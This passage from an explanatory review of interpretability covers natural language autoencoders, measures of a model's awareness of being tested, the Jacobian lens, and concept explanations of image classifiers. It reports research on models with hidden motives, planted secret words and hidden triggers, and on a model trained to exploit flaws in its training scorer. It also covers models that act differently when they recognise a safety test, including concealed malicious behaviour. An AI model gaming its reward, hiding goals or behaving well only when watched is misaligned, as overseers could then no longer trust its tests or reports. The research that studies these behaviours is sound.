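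Training did remove text that took up space without helping the reconstructor. In another version, the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every warm-start summary, and it disappeared from the explanations within the first 12 per cent of reinforcement learning. But training creates no comparable pressure to remove false statements that help the reconstructor.

The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the text in Anthropic's configuration for it, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a larger model. The Opus 4.6 NLA's claims are far more accurate, though its FVE is lower, at 0.61. The judge checked claims only against the text, so a claim that is false of the text could still describe the model's internal state correctly, for example if the model had represented the text incorrectly.

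### Codes that a reader can't see

A verbalizer and reconstructor trained together might also develop a private code, in which words carry information unrelated to their ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. This rules out a code that depends heavily on exact wording, but not one that depends on false content, because a French translation would preserve a false mention of "Portuguese fishing villages".

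In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes of this second kind in artificial data, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on some false statements. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of these statements but still used the true ones, which suggests that the false ones had acquired a meaning specific to the original pair. These were toy models, so the finding shows that such codes can develop, but not that they are common in NLAs for large models.

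Dingeto also tested the NLA released for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing single claims in its explanations with false ones. Reconstruction measurably depended on only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound because the test often misses information that is present. Still, reconstruction held up under paraphrase and got much worse when he masked the content words, so it seems to depend mostly on the gist of an explanation and much less on its specific facts.

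### Identifying a state and saying what it does

Most of these tests concern statements about the text, but people who use NLAs to explain behaviour usually care more about statements about the model, such as what it is planning or why it gave an answer. In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that reconstruction provides no check on statements about the model. They distinguish a clause that identifies a state, by giving enough information to pick it out, from one that characterises the state, by stating its role in the computation.

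Their example is an explanation with two clauses. The first clause identifies the state as one that fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". The second clause characterises it as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may need only the first clause, because apologetic words already pick out the right region of activation space. If so, someone could delete the second clause or replace it with a false one without making the reconstruction any worse. But the three versions lead to different predictions about what would happen if a researcher suppressed the state:

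| Second clause | Prediction if a researcher suppresses the state |
|---|---|
| The model is deciding to soften bad news | Bad news becomes blunter |
| None | No prediction |
| The model is estimating the reader's social class | Answers adapt less to the reader's apparent class |

An intervention could therefore distinguish the versions even when their reconstruction scores are equal. The argument also holds if the second clause changes the reconstructed activation. The score then depends on whether the clause moves the reconstruction closer to the original activation, and a false clause could move it closer than the true one.

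In the editing experiments, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" changed both the reconstruction and the model's behaviour, but this may not answer this objection. Šekrst and Geld argue that the evidence comes from steering the model and observing its answers, and they are right that the reconstruction score adds nothing to it. They also point out that the edit may have worked like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that the state affects the choice of number, but not whether the state is a belief about rewards or a representation of the instructions.

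However, the argument doesn't show that characterising clauses are usually wrong. If an activation contains information about what the model is about to do, a true statement of its purpose may well improve reconstruction. We would need experiments to find out how often true statements improve reconstruction more than false ones.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran such an experiment on an NLA released for Qwen2.5-7B, though only with statements about the text. He compared pairs of explanations by checking which one the reconstructor turned into an activation closer to the original. The NLA's own explanation came closer than one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. It came closer than a copy with one claim changed only 60.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval of about 47 to 73 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

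In one conversation, he changed "trademark" to "copyright" and left the other eight claims alone. Changing a single claim like this increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by an average of 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that preserved every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. Rewording the text without changing its meaning therefore made the reconstruction less accurate than making one claim false did.

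This fits the distinction between identifying a state and describing it correctly, but the 60.2 per cent is hard to interpret. Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original explanations were true, and Lek and colleagues found that most claims made by the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA have no support in the text. If a claim was already false, replacing it with another false claim leaves the reconstructor no difference in truth to detect. If only 30 per cent of the altered claims were originally true, a reconstructor that was right on 84 per cent of those and at chance on the rest would also score 60.2 per cent (0.3 × 84 + 0.7 × 50). The test would be more informative if it used only claims that someone had first checked against the conversation.

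### When there is nothing to check against

Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text", but warns that explanations can be wrong and advises readers to corroborate them with independent evidence. Šekrst and Geld object that this advice is easiest to follow where it's least needed. Researchers can check an explanation of a rhyme by steering, and one of language switching by searching the training data. But nobody has a record of the truth to compare with an explanation of a hidden goal or a deliberate deception in a commercial model.

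Researchers can partly get around this by training a model to have a property they already know. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated investigator without access to the training data had to find the hidden motive of a model trained to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in its own training. The investigator succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3 per cent without one. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, whose training had included documents about those flaws, so it may have drawn on what it learned from those documents as well as on the activations.

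In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. An NLA described the difference between each altered model's activations and those of the original, and it recovered the secret word for most of the models. This success with planted secrets makes it more credible that NLAs can find a concealed goal, but it doesn't measure how often they would miss one that arose unplanned or report one that wasn't there.

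Šekrst and Geld also propose a test that doesn't need a record of the truth. A researcher edits the characterising clause and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the clause remains unverified. Otherwise, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether its behaviour changes as expected from the clause. In the softening example, the researcher could change "soften" to "state bluntly" and see whether steering makes the model deliver bad news more bluntly. The test needs the same control as the rabbit experiment, because a vector for bluntness might make any answer blunter. With that control, it could also provide evidence about hidden goals when no record exists, though this evidence would be less direct than a search of the training data.

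### Does the model "believe" that it is being evaluated?

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better than it would in real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they might also suspect one without writing it down. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer and declined without mentioning any suspicion. But an NLA explanation from that conversation contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

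To measure how often the model appears aware of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each conversation. They counted a conversation as showing awareness if the explanation for any of these tokens referred to a test or benchmark. Anthropic reports that this method found awareness in 26 per cent of problems in a well-known programming benchmark, 16 per cent of conversations in a test of destructive coding, and less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

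These percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens. If each token independently had a 0.6 per cent chance of such an explanation, the chance of at least one in 50 tokens would be 1 − 0.994⁵⁰, or 26 per cent. It would be 6 per cent for 10 tokens and 70 per cent for 200. The team therefore recommend using the measure only for comparisons. They also found that the NLA measure missed some suspicion in the blackmail test, where it detected suspicion less often than the model wrote about being tested.

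Since no one can observe the belief directly, the team checked whether the measure changed when the belief should:

- It was higher on tests than in ordinary use. It exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 tests, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned being tested.
- It rose when the team steered the model towards a representation of being tested and fell when they steered away from it.
- It stayed the same or fell when they rewrote test questions to sound more realistic, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

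This is good evidence that the NLA picks up something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld argue that it doesn't show that the state is a belief, because a state that represents how artificial a prompt is, or the format of a benchmark, would change in the same way. Some explanations counted as aware support their point. One described the text as "Consistent with swebench task format" and another as "a complex GPQA-style question", both of which refer to benchmarks by name. A student can recognise an exam-style question in a textbook without believing they are sitting an exam. The measure also flagged two of 50 real programming conversations, both of which were about designing tests.

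The wording of the explanations can't settle the question either. The verbalizer first learnt from summaries in which Claude described what a model must be "thinking about", so it may use psychological language whatever the state does. More informative evidence would come from cases where the rival descriptions lead to different predictions:

| Case | Belief in a test | Benchmark format | Artificial prompt |
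|---|---|---|---|
| A user needs the answer to a benchmark-style question for real work | Low | High | Low |
| A realistic test that the model has good reason to recognise | High | Low | Low |
| A user openly asks for help with an invented story | Low | Low | High |

A belief should also affect behaviour. If the model behaves well because it believes it's being watched, removing the internal state that represents this belief should make it behave worse, even though the prompt is still formatted as a test. Researchers have run a version of this experiment using a different method for reading internal states.

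### States that a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. For each word or fragment in a model's vocabulary, the method finds a direction in activation space that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. It calculates how a small change to an activation at one layer would alter the model's final layer, and averages the result over 1,000 texts:

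J = average of ∂(final activation, now or later) / ∂(current activation)

The averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to output. For example, when researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. Unlike an NLA, the lens doesn't use a second language model that could invent details, but it outputs only a ranked list of words.

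In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed these representations, the model could show malicious behaviour that it had otherwise concealed. This is causal evidence, which the NLA measure lacked, that the state affects how the model behaves in a test. It doesn't establish what the state represents, because a model could treat a scenario less seriously if it believed either that the story was fictional or that someone was testing it.

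The paper also reports that only a small set of the model's representations are ready to be put into words in this way. When this set was suppressed, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it had difficulty with more complex internal reasoning. So the states that are easiest to put into words seem especially important for deliberate reasoning, which is encouraging for explanations in English. The lens may underestimate how much can be put into words, since it covers only concepts that match a single token.

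This result doesn't set a strict limit on NLAs, because a trained verbalizer might describe a state that the target model would never mention itself. But NLAs also leave a residual, which at an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 is 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it. If such a trigger were in the residual, the explanation could read well and reconstruct most of the activation without mentioning it.

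## Image classifiers: how much accuracy a short explanation gives up

Natural language autoencoders use several short passages to describe a single activation. People usually want a much shorter explanation, such as "the network classifies this photo as a bedroom because there is a bed in it". Researchers have measured how much accuracy such short explanations lose for image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into categories. They have compared short lists of visible objects with the network's answers, and tested how long a list people can use.

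### Explaining a scene by its objects

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a network that assigns each photo to one of 365 kinds of scene. They ran it on photos in which people had already marked the objects, then fitted a weight for each object so that the weighted sums reproduced the network's choices. In the example they showed to volunteers, the score for "golf course" starts at 3.71. Grass adds 2.61, sky adds 1.85 and a person adds 1.03, while a building subtracts 1.94, a wall 1.75 and a road 0.87. Absent objects don't change the score. A photo with only grass and sky scores 3.71 + 2.61 + 1.85 = 8.17. A photo with a building, sky, a person and a road scores 3.78 for "golf course" and 5.83 for "street", so of these two scenes the explanation predicts "street".

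Ramaswamy and colleagues define the correctness of an explanation as the share of photos on which the highest-scoring scene is also the network's answer. This is behavioural agreement, because the formula could pick the right scene even if the network computed nothing about grass. Their volunteers saw a chart in which correctness rose with the number of concepts. An invented example shows why it rises and why it may stop short of 100 per cent. Suppose the network sorts 100 photos like this:

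| Photos | Listed objects in them | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | bed | bedroom |
| 25 | sofa | living room |
| 20 | bed, desk | student room |
| 10 | bed, sofa | hotel room |
| 5 | bed | hotel room |

The best explanation that uses only beds is "bedroom if there is a bed, otherwise living room", which matches 65 answers. Adding desks raises this to 85, and adding sofas raises it to 95. The last five photos contain the same listed objects as the ordinary bedrooms, so no rule about beds, desks and sofas can separate them. The residual includes whatever makes the network answer "hotel room" for these five photos.

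### How long a list people can use

One real explanation for "bedroom" lists 37 concepts, from bed (+4.2) and coffee table (−1.5) down to flower (−0.1). To find out whether people could use such lists, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 volunteers online. The volunteers marked which of the listed objects they saw in a photo and then guessed which of four scenes the network had chosen. Some volunteers saw ten example photos for each scene instead of a list.

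| Explanation | Median time per photo | Objects present that people marked | Correct predictions of the network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photos | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the three lists, the last column shows how often the formula picked the network's answer when it used the objects volunteers marked. The volunteers and the formula chose different scenes almost half the time. The differences in that column are small compared with the variation in individual results, which had a standard deviation of 22 to 30 percentage points.

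Longer lists took more time and didn't help. However, the study used only photos on which the formula would match the network's output if someone marked every object correctly. It therefore measured the burden a long list places on the reader but not the list's main advantage, which is that it matches the network on more photos.

When the volunteers could see the correctness of each option, 28 per cent preferred 8 concepts, 33 per cent preferred 16, 21 per cent preferred 32 and only 6 per cent preferred 64. The team recommend a limit of 32, although existing methods use hundreds of concepts or more. They warn that the volunteers knew little about machine learning, and that a developer might accept a longer list to get higher correctness.

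The form of the concepts matters as well as their number. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, kept the list at 16 concepts and compared two ways of writing them down. In one, each concept was simply present or absent. In the other, it could take any numerical value. They then measured the distance between the explanation's scores for the scenes and the network's own scores:

| Scenes to distinguish | Any numerical value | Present or absent |
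|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 0.93 | 4.20 |
| 16 broad groups | 1.26 | 2.95 |
| 20 specific scenes | 2.20 | 4.12 |

Yes-or-no concepts are easier to read than numerical ones, but they made the gap about 2 to 4.5 times as large. Part of the increase may be due to the source of the values, since the yes-or-no values came from the people who had marked the photos and the numerical ones came from the network's activations. A number read from the activations can carry information unrelated to the concept it is named after, which would improve the fit without making the explanation truer.

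### The photos shape the explanation

An explanation of this kind also depends on which photos the researchers use to fit it. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene network twice, once with 19,733 photos from a collection called ADE20k and once with 10,103 from another called Pascal. The objects with the largest weights were often quite different:

| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
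|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The network was the same both times, so the dog probably comes from the photos rather than from how the network recognises corn fields. Dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of the Pascal photos and 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k ones. Pascal's bedroom photos also tend to show a person or an animal lying on a bed, with little of the room visible.

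Other methods had the same problem. Sixty of 123 neurons received very different labels from the two collections, much as neuron 221 in BERT seemed to change meaning from one dataset to another. TCAV finds a direction in activation space for each concept. The directions it found for the same concept in the two collections had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, although each identified the concept fairly well in its own collection.

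The team also estimated an upper bound on how much of the network's behaviour a concept explanation fitted to these photos could capture. They kept the network's internal features, reset its final layer, and retrained that layer to reproduce the network's original answers. The retrained layer matched only 63.7 per cent of the answers on Pascal and 75.7 per cent on ADE20k, even though it could use all of those features instead of a list of objects. A bird classifier reached 89.3 per cent in the same test, with photos that resembled its training data. An explanation of the scene network therefore needs to state which kind of photos it covers, such as those in ADE20k, and even for those it can't be expected to match every answer.

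### Why a bathtub can be harder to learn than a bathroom

The explanation "It's a bathroom because there is a bathtub" suggests that the network first recognises the bathtub and then infers the room. To test whether this order is plausible, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained probes to recognise the concepts. They scored the probes and the scene network by average precision, which is high when photos that contain the thing rank above those that don't, and adjusted the scores for how common each thing is. "Bathroom" scored 43.3, higher than any of the five most important concepts in its explanation: toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1) and screen door (9.6).

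This was the usual pattern. The median was 7.6 per cent for concepts and 37.5 per cent for scenes. In a standard collection of bird photos, the medians were 2.3 per cent for concepts and 65.9 per cent for species.

The difference is likely due in part to size, since a bathroom fills the whole photo, while a screen door may take up a small corner of it. The scene network also had a large set of photos labelled by scene, whereas the team trained a probe for any concept with more than ten examples. A low score may mean that the probe had too little data, not that the network can't recognise the object. The probes were also linear, so they could miss something that the network does represent, as with "black" in Othello-GPT. Still, a network that recognises bathrooms much better than bathtubs probably doesn't identify bathrooms mainly by their bathtubs. It might use the overall look of the room,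 and the weight for "bathtub" would then reflect only that bathtubs are usually found in bathrooms.

Even a concept that passes this test may be the wrong one. NetDissect reported that a network that had learnt to recognise airfields and hangars had also learnt the concept "airplane". Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that this is an interpretation of the evidence, which is that a neuron responds to certain regions of certain photos. People see an airplane there, but the network may respond to "a shiny tube with horizontal bars". Both descriptions fit the same regions, just as several meanings can fit one word in Quine's argument.

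Räz notes that the ambiguity remains even if people inspect the regions themselves instead of using NetDissect's fixed list of concepts. He suggests combining several methods and using artificial images, which can separate things that normally occur together. Here, a researcher could show the network a matt airplane and a polished pipe with bars across it. If the neuron responded only to the pipe, the label "airplane" would be a projection, even though it had correctly picked out every hangar photo in the original collection.

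### Useful patterns that people don't see

Image classifiers use patterns that people don't notice, so a list of objects can't include them. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are pictures changed so slightly that people see no difference, but the network puts them in another category. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), argued that the changes often add patterns that really help predict the category.

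*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes the main experiment. Ilyas and colleagues made invisible changes to pictures so that a network misclassified them, then relabelled each picture with the wrong category. To a person, the pictures would simply look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained on this set could nevertheless classify ordinary pictures. It could not have learnt what cats look like from a visible dog, so the invisible changes must have contained something that ordinary pictures of cats also contain. In one version, the wrong labels were chosen at random, so the visible content was no guide to the label. In another, the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong category, and the new network still learnt the invisible patterns.

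Researchers call these patterns non-robust features. A feature is useful if it correlates with a category. It is robust if the correlation survives a small adversarial change to the image, and non-robust if such a change makes it point to another category. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical images and notes that such features generally look like noise to people when isolated. A doctor reading a list of anatomical concepts would therefore learn nothing about these features, even though they may affect the classifier's answer. This does not settle whether they are alien concepts, which nobody could learn to understand.

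More recently, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argued that some adversarial examples don't use non-robust features but exploit blind spots in one particular network, so not everything in the residual is a real pattern in the world. *Natural Jammers* (2026) found that networks trained to resist adversarial changes do better than standard ones on some unaltered test pictures, and it attributed the standard networks' failures to non-robust features. If that is right, these features can cause mistakes in everyday use. These results don't show how much of the scene network's residual consists of non-robust features, but they do show that an explanation can name every object correctly and still leave out part of the reason for the network's answer.

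### Concept scores that carry more than the concept

One way to avoid a residual is to build a network that has to use the concepts. A concept bottleneck model first gives a picture a score for each concept on a list, then computes its answer from those scores. This should make the explanation accurate, but the scores often carry information beyond the concepts, a problem researchers call leakage.

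Suppose a model has to distinguish four equally common bird species. Species A and B have black wings, and C and D don't. Knowing whether the wings are black narrows the four species down to two, which is 1 bit of information. Now suppose the model's score for "black wings" is 0.95 for A, 0.85 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.05 for D. If a score above 0.5 means "yes", the concept is right for every bird. But the exact score is different for each species, so it carries 2 bits, and the model can identify the species from a number that is supposed to describe only the wings. In general,

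leakage = (information in the score about the answer) − (information in the true concept about the answer),

which is 2 − 1 = 1 bit in this case. A score can also leak information about other concepts on the list.

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the answers worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that raises its score for the correct answer "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team within the concept "young". *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines measures of both kinds of leakage and compares pairs of models that have similar evaluation scores but leak different amounts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied two such measures to four designs, with one training run each:

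| Design | Leakage about the answer | Leakage about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| CBM (the basic concept bottleneck model) | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

ECBM looks best, but its result isn't reassuring. It predicts the answer from the picture rather than from its concepts, so it can use the information without leaking it through its scores. The measurements are also somewhat delicate. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested another measure on artificial data and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate the information.

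Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is useful because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, though most researchers in this field want to eliminate it. If a list for classifying animals leaves out "scales", a model that can use only the listed concepts will do badly on reptiles. Leakage can supply the missing information. He also argues that leakage need not stop people from correcting the model. A radiologist who knows that an X-ray shows bone spurs can set that concept by hand, which should improve the model's answer. To preserve this ability, he proposes training models to answer well when every concept has its true value.

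Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that someone who reads a leaky model's concept scores can't fully reconstruct its reasoning, but he argues that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if its list of concepts is incomplete. This seems too hasty, because without leakage or a bypass, the listed concepts would account for how such a model gets from concepts to answer, even when the answer is wrong. The model would make more mistakes, though, so designers have to choose between better performance and stated reasons that are closer to the model's actual ones.

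### When an inaccurate explanation helps

An inaccurate description can still be useful. Angela Potochnik argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that scientists rely on idealisations, assumptions they know to be false, because these help them pick out a causal pattern in a complicated world. Catherine Elgin calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods" in *True Enough* (2017). An idealisation helps when what it leaves out doesn't matter to the question. For example, the ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. This causes only a tiny error when calculating the pressure in a bicycle tyre. But a gas of such molecules would never turn into a liquid, so the same idealisation can't explain condensation.

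Will Fleisher applies this idea to machine learning in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). He argues that a simple explanation of a complicated model can work as an idealised model of it, and help people understand it even though the two don't match exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, but they point out that brevity alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original without being easier to understand.

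Cynthia Rudin takes the opposite view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation that agreed with a model everywhere would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong a tenth of the time, a person can't tell whether it is wrong about their own case, and so can't trust the explanation or the model. She recommends models simple enough to need no separate explanation.

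Each position is right about a different kind of question. An explanation of what the photos that a network calls bedrooms have in common describes a general pattern, so it can be useful despite a few exceptions. But an explanation of why a network rejected a particular patient's scan has no value if it is wrong about that scan, even if it is accurate on average. Rudin's remedy also has limits for images, because a model designed around readable concepts may still use information that its concepts don't name. Preventing this leakage can reduce performance if the list of concepts is incomplete.

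Fleisher's defence needs evidence that the omitted part makes no difference. There is such evidence for the network that adds modulo 113, because removing everything outside its five frequencies left its answers as good as before. The lists of objects for the scene network come with no comparable test. Non-robust features are a reason for doubt. They may matter little for a rough account of what bedrooms look like, but a great deal for predicting when a small change to the photo will change the answer.

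### A 95 per cent match and 100 harmful decisions

Suppose a network makes 10,000 decisions about medical scans, and 100 of them are harmful because they declare a dangerous tumour harmless. A short explanation correctly predicts 9,500 of the decisions. How many of the harmful ones it misses depends on where its 500 errors fall:

| | Errors spread evenly | Errors clustered on harmful decisions |
|---|---|---|
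| Harmful decisions it predicts | 95 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Harmless decisions it predicts | 9,405 of 9,900 | 9,500 of 9,900 |
| All decisions it predicts | 9,500 of 10,000 | 9,500 of 10,000 |

An explanation that matches 95 per cent of a network's decisions will miss about 5 of 100 harmful decisions if its errors are spread evenly, but it could miss all 100 if its errors cluster on them. Such clustering is quite plausible, because researchers fit an explanation to the network's typical behaviour, while harmful decisions may come from unusual scans on which the network relies on something the explanation omits.

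The difference hardly matters for teaching. A student can get a first idea of what the network detects from either explanation, as long as the teacher mentions that there are exceptions.

For a developer who wants to find faults, by contrast, the 500 mismatches are a good place to look, as McGrath and colleagues found when they studied their probe's worst errors on AlphaZero. In the clustered case, a fifth of the mismatches are harmful decisions, so the developer would quickly find some. But a developer who studied only the explanation would find nothing wrong.

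Safety assurance is the most demanding use because it needs an upper limit on the harm. Overall agreement gives a very weak limit, since the explanation's errors could all fall on harmful decisions. At 99 per cent agreement, the explanation gets 100 of the 10,000 decisions wrong, so it could miss all 100 harmful ones. Overall agreement alone can guarantee that it misses no more than 5 only if it matches at least 9,995 of the 10,000 decisions.

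Checking the harmful decisions directly is far more efficient, because a random sample of 200 decisions would contain only about two of them. If doctors can identify harmful decisions independently, an auditor could check 50 of them and expect two or three mismatches in the first case and 50 in the second. This doesn't help with kinds of harm that nobody has thought to look for, and Rudin's objection is most convincing there.

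### Which measure of accuracy?

So far, a single number has stood for how well an explanation matches the network, but different measures can disagree about which of two explanations is better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine this for explanations that select the important parts of an input or give each part a weight. Among the measures they compare are these:

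- Sufficiency: keep only the parts that the explanation names. The network's score for its answer should fall as little as possible.
- Comprehensiveness: remove the parts that the explanation names. The score should fall as much as possible.
- Infidelity: change the input in various ways. The explanation's weights should predict how much the score changes.

They prove that any two of these can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. To see how, take an invented photo that a network calls a kitchen:

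| Objects left in the photo | Score for "kitchen" |
|---|---|
| stove, sink, cabinets | 0.9 |
| sink, cabinets | 0.8 |
| stove, cabinets | 0.6 |
| stove | 0.5 |
| sink | 0.3 |

One explanation is "because of the stove" and the other is "because of the sink". Keeping only the stove lowers the score by 0.4, and keeping only the sink lowers it by 0.6, so sufficiency favours the stove. Removing the stove lowers the score by 0.1, and removing the sink lowers it by 0.3, so comprehensiveness favours the sink. Both measurements are correct, because the stove contributes more by itself, the sink contributes more in combination with the cabinets, and "because of" could refer to either kind of contribution.

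Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight measures in a common form and find that the measures differ in how they interpret the explanation, which changed inputs they use to test it, and how they combine the results. The researchers conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete, and that the rest of the requirement has to come from the explanation's purpose. Purpose also matters for lists of concepts. *UFO* distinguishes explanations that match the network's scores for every scene, which help a developer find faults, from those that match only its final answer, which may be enough for a user. In the example of the scans, averaging over all decisions makes the two cases look equal, but averaging over only the harmful ones separates them completely. All eight measures use only the network's outputs, so none of them checks whether an explanation describes the right internal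 steps.

Their main example concerns loans. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit has to state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed finding these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved one and dividing the difference in their scores among the factors. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points on their own, and recent credit applications add 2.5. The method assigns 2 points each to the short history and the heavy use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the recent applications.

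This division of responsibility is fair, but it may not help the applicant. Correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the reasons named. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem, but it would fail when a penalty applies if at least one of two factors is bad. When both are bad, changing only one makes no difference, so the notice would list neither.
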